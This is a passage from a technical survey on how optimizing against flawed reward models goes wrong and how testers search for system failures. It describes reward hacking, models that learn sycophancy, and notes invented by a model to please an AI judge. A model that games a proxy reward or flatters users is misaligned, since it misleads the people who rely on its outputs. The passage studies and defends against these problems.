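If p is 10^-9 and a is 1%, this is only about 0.15 nats. The output has become ten million times as likely, but the KL divergence multiplies the logarithm of that factor, about 16, by the output's new probability of 0.01. A 0.1-quantilizer can raise the same output's probability to at most 10^-8.

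The quantilizer nevertheless moves further from the base distribution in KL divergence. It makes every output in the top tenth ten times as likely, so its divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. A model with the same divergence that favored only the single rare output could produce it 13% of the time.

Training favors the rare output this much only if its reward is high enough. If all the other outputs have equal rewards, the tilted distribution gives the rare one a probability of 1% when its reward exceeds theirs by about 16 times beta. That difference is 1.6 at beta = 0.1, but only 0.016 at beta = 0.001.

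### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if extremely large errors are not rare enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for heavy-tailed rewards. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential:

e^(tx) · P(reward > x) → ∞ for every t > 0

If the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target average reward and any positive limit on KL divergence from the base model, some policy exceeds the target while staying below the limit. In the proof, this policy makes rewards above a high threshold slightly more common. For example, if P(reward > x) is 1/x³ for x above 1, the average reward is 1.5 and rewards above a million have a probability of 10^-18. Raising that probability to one in 10,000 increases the average reward to about 150, with a KL divergence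 of 0.003 nats. Using a threshold of a billion and a new probability of one in 10 million gives the same average reward with a KL divergence of less than 0.00001 nats.

In the first case, the other 99.99% of outputs are distributed as before. If true value is light-tailed, so that extreme rewards come from errors, the policy's average true value is no higher than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

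The result holds even if errors depend on true value, but it shows only that such policies exist. With heavy-tailed rewards, the penalized reward has no maximum at any beta, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely grow together, which could still improve true value. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL at a fixed target, as some developers do, because they expect a model trained this way to gain more by making its exploits more extreme than by improving its answers.

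Light-tailed errors are much less harmful if they are independent of true value. The tilted distribution multiplies an output's base probability by exp((V + X)/beta), where V is its true value and X its error. This factor is the product of exp(V/beta) and exp(X/beta), so if V and X are independent, and their tails are thin enough for the tilted distribution to exist, tilting changes the distribution of V exactly as it would if the proxy had no errors. The errors increase the KL divergence but don't reduce true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that average true value then grows without limit as beta approaches zero, provided that V has no upper limit.

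Independence is essential here. In a counterexample from the same work, V follows a standard bell curve, and the proxy has errors only when V is between −1 and 1. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every value of V, but they are large enough that nearly all the highest scores belong to outputs in this range. However strict the selection, the average true value never rises much above 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but selection favors the top of the range, so it is 1.)

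The shape of the error distribution's tail matters for quantilizers too. Suppose half of all outputs are good, with a true value of 1, and the rest have a value of 0. A rule keeps the top fraction q by score. The next table compares independent errors from a standard normal distribution with errors that exceed x with probability 1/x³.

| Fraction kept (q) | Share of good outputs, bell-curve errors | Share of good outputs, heavy-tailed errors |
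|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 78% |
| 1% | 95% | 65% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 53% |
| 0.0001% | 99.5% | 51% |

Stricter selection keeps improving the result when errors follow a bell curve, but when errors are heavy-tailed, it gradually brings the share of good outputs back to the base distribution's 50%. Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of the heavy-tailed result for independent errors with much heavier tails than true value. The online post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* notes that capping how much likelier any action can become still yields a benefit when errors are heavy-tailed. In the table, this holds for moderate values of q, but the benefit disappears as the cap loosens.

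Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails by examining two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token strings with each, and used the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Starling's scores for the written texts were close to a bell curve, and so were the smaller model's scores for random strings. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings had heavy tails.

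They also used a search algorithm, originally designed to find adversarial prompts, to look for strings with very high rewards. The best one scored only 2.24, and the chat model's log-probability for it was about −1,340. Producing this string 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, whereas the exploit in the theorem gains a lot of reward with little divergence.

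This is fairly good evidence of light tails in these two models, although the search could cover only a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings. The search also measured the tail of the reward, not of the error. If the errors are light-tailed, the decline that Gao and colleagues observed probably comes from errors that depend on true value, as Kwa and colleagues suggest. Other rewards could be heavy-tailed, such as a trading agent's, because financial returns are heavy-tailed. Capping that reward would prevent catastrophic Goodhart but would also remove the agent's incentive to avoid enormous losses.

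### The hacking threshold

When stronger selection eventually does harm, a developer needs to know where to stop. Suppose a proxy ranks outputs correctly except that the top 5% are worthless. Let z be the share of base outputs that score below a given output, and let its true value be z up to 0.95 and zero above that. Best-of-n sampling then has an average true value of

n/(n + 1) · 0.95^(n + 1)

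This is 0.45 for a single draw, 0.62 at n = 4, 0.32 at n = 20 and less than 0.01 at n = 100, while the average proxy reward rises throughout. Khalaf and colleagues call the best value of n, here 4, the hacking threshold.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as selection gets stronger, true value rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction once, either from rising to falling or the reverse. They claim this for any bounded true reward, which is too general. If outputs at proxy rank z, scaled from 0 to 1, have an average true value of z − z^10 + z^100, then the average true value under best-of-n sampling rises to 0.55 at n = 3, falls to 0.45 at n = 25 and rises again to 0.92 at n = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem does hold for best-of-n sampling when true value has at most one turning point as proxy rank increases.

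Their method, HedgeTune, looks for the turning point. A developer collects proxy scores and true scores for a sample of outputs, converts the proxy scores to ranks, and solves

∫ v(z) · (1 + n ln z) · z^(n−1) dz = 0

where v(z) is the average true value at rank z. The left-hand side is the rate at which true value changes with n. In the example above, the solution is 3.94, which rounds to 4.

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks among the n candidates with probabilities proportional to exp(reward/temperature). At the best temperature, true value and proxy reward have zero covariance among the outputs it returns. A third option, Best-of-Poisson, draws n at random around a set average before each selection. If the proxy scores are converted to ranks, its KL divergence differs by at most 0.007 nats from that of a tilted distribution with the same average reward, so it can imitate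 tilting with little computation and no training.

Khalaf and colleagues tested these methods on 60,000 responses to a single prompt, using a proxy reward that they reversed for the top-scoring outputs. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, a well-chosen temperature gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n sampling once n reached about 50. They also trained small proxies on preferences generated by a larger reward model, which served as the true reward. Some of these proxies were misleading at every level of selection, so the best setting for them was not to select at all.

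The method's main limitation is that it needs true scores, including for enough high-scoring outputs to locate the turning point. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes checking a reward model's calibration in the tail before deployment, which also requires an independent source of ground truth.

### Best-of-n regret and chi-squared regularization

Without true scores, a developer may still have an estimate of the proxy's average squared error, ε². Huang and colleagues, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this figure to bound regret, which is how far the selected output's average true reward falls below that of an ideal policy. The central step follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If e(x) is the size of the proxy's error on an output x, then

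Σ s(x) e(x) ≤ √(Σ s(x)²/p(x)) · √(Σ p(x) e(x)²)

The second factor is ε. The sum inside the first factor is the average density ratio over the selected outputs, which is at most n for best-of-n sampling, so the average error is at most ε√n. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.1, the bound is 0.2 at n = 4. At n = 100 it is 1, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1 anyway. The same reasoning gives a bound of ε/√q for a q-quantilizer.

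A small n keeps this error low, but the samples may not include a good output. Huang and colleagues show that even with the best possible n, the regret of best-of-n sampling can be as large as about ε^(2/3), whereas a better method can keep it proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, and leaving out other factors, these regrets are about 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the better method. No method can guarantee a regret below ¼ · ε · √C, where C is the average density ratio of the ideal policy.

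Their alternative penalizes the quantity that appears in the inequality. The chi-squared divergence is

½ · (Σ s(x)²/p(x) − 1)

Raising an output from 10^-9 to 1% costs about 50,000 on this measure, compared with 0.15 nats of KL. A 0.1-quantilizer's chi-squared divergence is only 4.5. Maximizing the average reward minus beta times the chi-squared divergence leads to

s(x) = p(x) · max(0, (r(x) − λ)/beta)

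where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An output's probability now grows in a straight line with its reward instead of exponentially, and anything that scores below λ is dropped.

In the earlier five-output example, the chi-squared solution at beta = 1 gives the flawed output E a probability of 0.9% and has an average proxy reward of 2.61. Tilting needs a beta of about 2 to reach the same average reward, and it then gives E a probability of 5%. A 0.1-quantilizer has a higher average reward than both, 3.56, and gives E a probability of 1%.

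Huang and colleagues sample from the chi-squared solution by drawing outputs from the base model and accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. The number of draws needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/beta. The same procedure for a tilted distribution can need exponentially many. Draws beyond the number needed don't weaken the guarantee.

In tests with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on grade-school mathematics problems, choosing the best of 8,192 answers with a weak reward model reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%. With a larger reward model, ordinary best-of-n sampling improved accuracy by 13.1% and the chi-squared method by 12.4%. These figures use the best beta for each task, and many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The method is therefore more useful for limiting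 the harm from a bad reward model than for getting more from a good one.

Adding noise can also limit the harm. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) adds random noise to each output's score before choosing the highest, which aims to protect the privacy of the people whose judgments trained the reward model. With a suitable noise distribution, this is equivalent to soft best-of-n sampling. If the proxy's errors follow a bell curve with variance v and the noise has scale σ, the average error of the selected output levels off at v/σ as n grows, while under ordinary best-of-n sampling it grows without limit. With the right amount of noise, the regret matches the best achievable rate. Huang and colleagues warn that tilting can miss this rate at every beta, but they allow for errors of any shape, while *Privacy Without Regret* assumes a bell curve.

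### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

Chi-squared regularization limits how far the whole distribution can move, regardless of which responses the proxy is wrong about. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) find this too conservative, because it also holds back good responses that are slightly unusual. Their method, caution, instead lowers the score of each response according to how unfamiliar it is. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and use its prediction error on a new response to measure unfamiliarity. Caution subtracts a multiple of this error from the proxy reward, then picks the highest-scoring of n responses.

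Yu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing among n answers from a 3-billion-parameter language model, for n up to 512. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
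| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning tasks | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Caution greatly reduced the decline at large n on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard. But on the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model worked best, which shows how misleading its scores had become. In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th.

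The method relies on typical answers being reasonably good. It can't help with an error that affects common outputs, and it may reject a correct but original solution. The predictor also has to be imperfect. More elaborate predictors reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but led to worse selection, because they also predicted unfamiliar responses well.

### Labeling the outputs that training will favor

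A developer can also correct the proxy before using it, by adjusting the reward model or AI judge to agree with experts' labels on a small sample of outputs. These outputs usually come from the current model, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can fail. If a judge overrates a kind of output that the model produces once in 1,000 attempts, a sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including one. When the sample includes none, the judge looks accurate, and training makes the overrated outputs common.

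Their alternative, envelope sampling, draws the outputs to label from a different distribution. It starts from all reward functions within a set distance of the current judge, any of which might be the true one. Training on each would produce a tilted model. The envelope weights each output by the highest probability that any of these models assigns to it, then normalizes the weights. This choice minimizes the worst-case density ratio between a possible trained model and the distribution used for labeling. The developer has to assume the distance, because they usually can't check how far the judge is from the truth.

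In practice, a developer trains a model against the uncorrected judge, then samples from it, accepting rarer outputs more often than common ones. Favoring rarer outputs matters when the judge overrates several kinds of output by different amounts. The trained model would mostly produce the most overrated kind, so labeling its outputs without this adjustment could miss the others.

Dandapanthula and colleagues calculate how many labels it takes to find every overrated output of a model that has K such outputs with total probability ε. Envelope sampling takes on the order of K log K labels, which is the best any method can do, while sampling from the base model takes 1/ε times as many.

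Their first experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. An AI judge scored the notes for completeness and overrated those with invented vital signs. The researchers used eight labeled notes to revise the judge's instructions. Only 1.6% of the base model's notes had three or more invented vital signs, so eight of them had about a 12% chance of including such a note.

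| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labeling base-model notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labeling envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The two trained models differed in quality by 0.095, with a 95% interval of 0.049 to 0.150. Completeness scores rose in both. Envelope sampling prevented the damage but hardly improved quality over the untrained model. A stronger AI model provided the labels and quality ratings in place of physicians, so the experiment doesn't show how experts would rate the notes.

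The second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A language model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement. The only possible answers were the correct one and the user's, so the researchers could calculate the tilted distribution exactly. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimization and 37.7% after. With 256 labels on answers drawn from the base model, the error rate after optimization was still above 33%, but with 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope, it was 2.1%. Labeling all 116 question-answer pairs took about 450 draws from the envelope, but more than 14,000 from the base model.

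### Whether matching a distribution protects against errors

Some researchers present distribution matching as a defense against reward errors. *TMPO* (2026) trains image generators to match a distribution based on the exponential of the reward, and offers this as a way to reduce reward hacking. Liu and colleagues, who developed GFlowRL, emphasize that their target keeps probability on several high-reward solutions instead of one.

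Keeping several outputs helps if the proxy slightly overrates only a few of them. Suppose 99 sound outputs have a reward of 1 and one flawed output has a reward of 1.1. Maximizing always picks the flawed output, while sampling in proportion to reward picks it about 1.1% of the time. A developer who samples a batch this way for further checking will find sound outputs in it.

But the protection comes from the shape of the target distribution, not from matching it. If the base distribution is uniform, tilting at beta = 0.1 gives the flawed output a probability of 2.7%, and tilting at beta = 0.01 gives it 99.6%. *GARDO* (2025), which also concerns image generators, applies the tilting formula to this problem. When two images have the same base probability and the proxy ranks the worse one higher, the optimal model produces the worse one more often. A sampler that exactly matches this target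 reproduces the error in full. In the five-output example at beta = 1, such a sampler chooses the harmful output 70% of the time, and a model that stopped training early could easily be safer.

Changing the direction of the KL penalty doesn't solve the problem either. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for image and video models, describes using a forward-KL penalty to anchor the model to existing data and so reduce reward hacking, and reports that theory and industrial-scale use support this remedy. But the penalty does little to stop a rare flaw from spreading, since raising an output's probability from 10^-9 to 1% adds only 0.01 nats of forward KL, compared with 0.15 nats of reverse KL.

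Matching can also spread errors more widely. If the proxy overrates 50 of the 100 outputs, giving them 1.1 instead of 1, a maximizer that settles on one output shows only one of these errors, while proportional sampling can produce any of the 50, with a combined probability of 52%. This is a disadvantage if the system acts on its samples, but it helps a developer find more of the proxy's errors.

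## The worst failure, the likeliest failure and the full range of failures

A developer who tests a finished system also has to choose an objective, and the right one depends on what the developer wants to learn. Engineers who test aircraft and driving systems have studied this choice closely because simulators let them run the same system millions of times.

### Five questions

In these simulations, a disturbance is anything outside the system's control, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or another driver's swerve. Each run has a sequence of disturbances x, which occurs with base probability p(x) in ordinary operation. A run fails if it breaks a safety rule, for example if two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. A search for failures can answer five questions, each with its own objective.

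| Question | Objective |
|---|---|
| Does any failure exist? | Find any x that fails |
| Which failure is worst? | Find the failing x that does the most harm |
| Which failure is likeliest? | Find the failing x with the highest p(x) |
| What kinds of failure are there? | Find at least one failing x from every mode |
| How often does each kind occur? | Add up p(x) over all failing x of that kind, or estimate the sum by sampling |

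*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls the task of finding any failure "falsification". Falsification often aims at the worst failure too, because many search algorithms minimize robustness, which measures how far a run stays from breaking the rule and turns negative when the run breaks it. But the run with the lowest robustness does not always do the most harm. A spacecraft that lands 50 meters off its pad on empty ground does less damage than one that lands 2 meters off and hits a fuel tank.

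A single failing run shows that a system can fail, but a search that finds no failures may have missed some. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) points out that stress tests and failure-rate estimates give no guarantees because they may not cover every scenario. Formal verification can prove that a mathematical model of a system never fails, but as Corso and colleagues note, it often doesn't scale to large systems. Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues cover both approaches in *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on testing autonomous systems.

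*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the probability of failure also shows whether any failure exists and which is most likely. Making the estimate requires finding failures, and a developer can then pick out the most likely one. But the estimate can be accurate even if the worst failure was never found.

### Three failures compared

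Suppose a system can fail in three ways. Harm is measured in arbitrary units, and the expected harm of each failure is its rate multiplied by its harm.

| Failure | Rate per use | Harm | Expected harm per use | Share of all failures | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^-3 | 1 | 0.001 | 99.0% | 62.5% |
| B | 10^-5 | 50 | 0.0005 | 0.99% | 31.3% |
| C | 10^-8 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00099% | 6.3% |

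Failure A is the most frequent and causes the most expected harm, followed by B and then C. The order by severity is the reverse. A search for the most likely failure finds A and a search for the most severe finds C, so both miss B, which causes nearly a third of the expected harm.

If a developer samples failures at the rates at which they occur, only about one in 101,000 is C. The developer would have to draw about 100,000 failures to expect a single C, and would still have a 37% chance of seeing none. Collecting that many failures by plain simulation would take about 100 million runs. A sample of 1,000 failures would contain about 990 of A and 10 of B. It would give a good estimate of the overall failure rate, but would have only a 1% chance of including C, the worst failure.

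The ranking by expected harm also depends on numbers that are hard to estimate. If C caused 100,000 units of harm instead of 10,000, it would tie with A. Developers usually have the least evidence about rare, severe failures, so a tenfold error is quite possible.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that finding a failure often reveals little, because almost any system can fail if its surroundings are hostile enough. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment. Engineers learn more from failures that could plausibly happen.

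AST trains a reinforcement learning agent to choose the disturbances. At each step, the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. At the end of the run, the agent receives a fixed bonus if the system failed, or a penalty equal to the miss distance if it didn't. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability. If the bonus is large enough, the agent therefore learns first to cause a failure and then to cause it by the most probable route. The severity of the failure doesn't affect the reward.

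Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It was being developed to replace an older system, TCAS. They found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 searches with two aircraft and in 25 of 100 with three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, plain random simulation with the same computing time as the search found none.

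These figures measure how often the search succeeded, not how often aircraft nearly collide. Each two-aircraft search began from positions chosen because they were likely to lead to a near-collision, and the likelihood score did not account for how probable those positions were. In one case, Lee and colleagues noted that it was unclear whether aircraft could get into the starting position.

They also adapted AST to find cases in which one system fails and the other doesn't. Using 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 that happened only with TCAS. Ordinary simulation of nearly 6 million encounters measured overall safety better, putting the probability of a near-collision at 0.0174% with ACAS X and 0.0218% with TCAS. The adapted search was more useful for finding the unusual situations in which ACAS X, the safer system, did worse, such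 as encounters at high vertical speed, where its later alerts can leave too little time.

The most likely single sequence may not belong to the most likely kind of failure. Suppose one kind of crash can happen through only one sequence, with a probability of one in a million, while another can happen through 1,000 sequences, each with a probability of one in 10 million. The second kind is 100 times as likely, but a perfect search for the most likely sequence returns a crash of the first kind.

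### Sampling from the failure distribution

The failure distribution is the base distribution restricted to runs that fail. It avoids this problem because it weights each kind of failure in proportion to its probability under the base distribution. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) notes that it is also the ideal proposal distribution for estimating the probability of failure.

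Drawing from it is difficult because failures are rare. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, use a diffusion model, a type of generative model that turns random noise into realistic examples in small steps. Their method, DiFS, begins by simulating ordinary disturbances and recording the robustness of each run. It then repeats four steps:

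1. Train the model to generate disturbances that lead to a requested level of robustness.
2. Request levels between the current threshold and failure.
3. Simulate the disturbances that the model generates.
4. Lower the threshold so that a set fraction of the new runs fall below it, and keep all the runs collected so far that are below the threshold for the next round of training.

Each round keeps the most dangerous runs, much as a quantilizer keeps its top fraction. The process stops when the threshold reaches the level that counts as failure.

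Delecki and colleagues tested DiFS on five systems. In one, a lunar lander receives noisy readings of its position and orientation and may miss its landing pad. Another is an automatic system that pulls an F-16 out of a dive. They compared DiFS with AST and with the cross-entropy method, which also tries to match the failure distribution but here represented it with a mixture of only two bell curves. Each method had the same number of simulations, 100,000 for the lander and the F-16.

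Plain simulation produced a reference sample of 1,000 true failures for each system. The lander fails about once in 1.8 million runs, so its sample took 2 billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. Coverage is the share of these true failures that have at least one generated sample nearby.

| System | Method | Samples that fail | Coverage of true failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | AST | 91% | 3% |
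| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy method | 0% | not reported |
| Lunar lander | DiFS | 67% | 88% |
| F-16 | AST | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy method | 42% | 34% |
| F-16 | DiFS | 69% | 98% |

On the lander, AST produced failures more reliably than DiFS, but they were nearly all alike. A developer would prefer AST for finding a single example but would learn far more from DiFS about how the lander fails. The cross-entropy method's results show that targeting the right distribution isn't enough if the model is too simple or the search never reaches a failure.

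Delecki and colleagues attribute AST's low coverage to its search for a single most likely failure. But AST can have low coverage without missing separate kinds of failure. They found two distinct clusters of disturbances for the lander but no distinct clusters for the F-16, where AST's coverage was even lower. The F-16 test adds 1,200 noise values to each run. If the noise follows a bell curve, the most likely failing sequence keeps most of these values near zero, which real noise almost never does. AST's result also varied greatly between its five training runs. An average of 41% with a standard deviation of 49 points would fit two runs that nearly always caused a crash and three that almost never did.

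High coverage doesn't prove that DiFS has the frequencies right. One generated sample near a true failure is enough to cover it, so a sampler could produce one cluster ten times too often and still get a high score. The frequencies also depend on the disturbance model. If real sensors fail in ways that have almost no probability under that model, even a perfect sample from the failure distribution will leave those failures out.

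### The argument for the worst case

The case for finding the worst failure first, however rare it is, rests on three premises:

- Someone chooses inputs in order to cause harm.
- The harm is irreversible, so later benefits can't make up for it.
- The system has so many uses that even very rare failures will occur.

The first premise can be enough by itself. Suppose one use in a million comes from an attacker who knows how to trigger failure C and does so every time. C's rate then rises from 10^-8 to about 10^-6, and its expected harm rises to about 0.01 per use, ten times that of A. The result would be almost the same if the original rate were 10^-12. About one such attacker in 10 million uses is enough for C to do as much expected harm as A.

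C's low base rate makes it hard to find by random search, which would take an attacker about 100 million attempts on average. But a directed search can be much faster. Lee and colleagues, for example, used AST to find near-collisions that random simulation missed. A failure's rarity in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence that an attacker won't find it.

However, a developer who faces attackers has a problem of coverage, because they need to find all the severe failures that the attackers could find, not only the worst one. After the developer fixes C, an attacker can still turn to B, so the worst possible harm in this example falls from 10,000 to 50. If the system had 20 other failures as severe as C, fixing C would achieve almost nothing.

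Irreversible harm is a reason to reject expected harm as the measure. Adding up harms treats one C as equal to 10,000 cases of A. If C kills someone and A delays a delivery, many people would refuse to trade a death for any number of late deliveries. They could instead limit the probability that C ever happens. Over 100 million uses, C has a 63% chance of happening at least once, and fixing A doesn't change this. Lowering that chance to 1% requires reducing C's rate to about 10^-10 per use. The limit removes the need to compare C with A, but the developer still has to estimate how often C occurs.

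A large number of uses adds less to the argument than it seems to. In 100 million uses, C happens once on average and does 10,000 units of harm, while A happens 100,000 times and does 100,000 units. More uses make C nearly certain, but they raise the expected harm from A and C in the same proportion, so A still does more. The third premise matters mainly together with the second, because a single occurrence then outweighs everything else.

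### The argument for the full distribution

When ordinary people use the system, harms add up, and there isn't enough time or money to fix every failure, a developer needs to know how often each failure occurs. Fixing only A removes 62.5% of the expected harm, compared with 6.3% for fixing only C.

The time each repair takes also matters. Suppose A takes ten weeks to fix, B takes two and C takes one. Each week spent on B removes 0.00025 units of expected harm per use, compared with 0.0001 for A or C. B is the best place to start, though a search for either the most likely or the worst failure would not have found it. If every repair were quick and free of side effects, the developer could fix all three in any order and wouldn't need their frequencies.

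The designers of ACAS X had a reason to care how often failures occur, because preventing them can have side effects. In some near-collisions that AST found, two aircraft were flying level at different heights when one suddenly climbed or dived toward the other. Lee and colleagues note that alerting earlier could prevent some of these, but would also mean more alerts overall. Designers have to weigh the risk of a collision against the burden of too many alerts, and the right balance depends on how often pilots behave this way.

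The same case shows that even under the first condition, ordinary use, the answers can be wrong if the disturbance model describes that use badly. Real pilots receive a notice about nearby traffic before they are told to climb or descend. The simulator did not include how this notice affects pilots, so Lee and colleagues expect sudden maneuvers to be even rarer than their model predicts. If an attacker took control of an aircraft, the model's frequencies would no longer apply.

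AST also found a fault in encounters between three aircraft, in which conflicting messages led the system to tell all of them to climb at the same rate. They then came closer together without gaining vertical separation. This was very rare, but the developers of both ACAS X and TCAS were working on it. The fault lay in how the systems coordinate, so correcting it wouldn't necessarily add alerts in ordinary encounters. When a failure is severe and its repair may not add such alerts, engineers can reasonably make the repair without knowing precisely how often the failure occurs.

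### Covering every kind without matching frequencies

Many tests fall between the two arguments. A developer may want one example of every kind of failure rather than 99,000 copies of A. If the score is the amount of harm, the rules from earlier sections can help. The next table applies several of them to the three failures.

| Rule for drawing failures | A | B | C | Draws needed to expect one C |
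|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest failure only | 100% | 0 | 0 | Never |
| In proportion to rate (the failure distribution) | 99.0% | 0.99% | 0.00099% | 101,001 |
| In proportion to rate × harm | 62.5% | 31.3% | 6.3% | 16 |
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3 |
| In proportion to harm | 0.01% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 1 |
| Worst failure only | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

If each kind of failure gets an equal share of the draws, a developer needs an average of 5.5 draws to see all three. Drawing in proportion to rate times harm takes longer, but each kind appears in proportion to the expected harm it causes, which suits a developer who also has to set priorities. Drawing in proportion to harm alone returns A only once in about 10,000 draws, which is the opposite fault to that of the failure distribution.

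A simpler option is to count only harms of 50 or more as failures. This excludes A, so C makes up one in 1,001 of the remaining failures instead of one in 101,001. This option suits a system with ordinary users but irreversible harms, since the developer gets realistic frequencies among the failures that matter most.

Giving each kind of failure an equal share requires a list of the kinds, which the developer is still trying to discover. Corso and colleagues describe measures that don't need such a list. Dispersion is the radius of the largest region of possible disturbances that the search has left untested. Star discrepancy shows whether any region got more or fewer tests than its size warrants. Both are useful when failures are extremely rare or nobody has a good model of how likely each disturbance is.

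These measures track how well the tests fill the space of disturbances, but a kind of failure may occupy only a tiny part of that space. They also become impractical as the number of disturbances grows. In the F-16 test, a grid with only two values for each of the 1,200 noise readings would have about 10^361 points. Corso and colleagues describe an alternative that measures coverage of the situations the system can reach, and suggest that testing could stop when further tests hardly increase it. But coverage would also grow slowly if the search kept returning to the same region, so slow growth does not prove that the developer has found every kind of failure.

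*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* looks for separate kinds of failure in a different way, by running several samplers from different starting points. One of its tests simulates a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk, with sensor errors and changes in the pedestrian's speed as the disturbances. A standard sampler moves from one sequence of disturbances to another and may never cross from one kind of crash to the next, so the method runs 20 samplers and takes 1,000 samples from each.

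This improves the chance of finding every kind of failure but can distort their frequencies. If 10 samplers start near each of two kinds of crash and never leave, each kind makes up half of the sample, even if one is 100 times as common as the other. The sample is still a useful list of failures to repair, but the developer would need to estimate how common each kind is before using it to predict accidents.

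### Average and consistent performance

Some language-model tests also cover kinds of failure but aren't designed to match their frequencies. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions. It includes only questions that at least one of several earlier models had gotten wrong, so the scores don't show how often models fail in everyday use.

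They ran each question six times on 18 models and calculated several scores from the results. The average score is the chance that a single attempt is correct. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it attempts each of the four versions in a family four times.

| Model | One attempt correct | At least one of four correct | All four correct | All 16 correct across a family |
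|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single attempt but 29.4 points behind on the strictest score, because errors have more chances to occur over 16 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the strictest scores would be even lower, at about 70% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 23% for Claude Opus 5.5. The actual scores are higher because errors cluster on particular questions.

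The pattern of errors can matter as much as their number. GPT-6.2 Astra's first three scores are almost equal, so it gets most questions right every time or wrong every time. GPT-6.2 Sol has nearly the same average, but more of its errors occur on some attempts and not others. If a user can recognize a correct answer and try again, Sol does at least as well, with 98.4% against Astra's 97.9%, a difference within the margin of error. Astra is better for an automated process where every answer has to be right. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues found that persistent and occasional failures each accounted for about half of the shortfall on the strictest score.

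Some failures also depended on small changes in wording or layout. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three versions together produced only 11 failures. A test that used only one of those three would probably have missed the problem.

Knowing the kinds of failure also helps a developer choose a remedy. About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in reading images. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, the model's strictest score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 points on vision questions. A developer who knew only the overall failure rate might increase the reasoning effort and still have most of the errors.

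## Generating attack prompts for red-teaming

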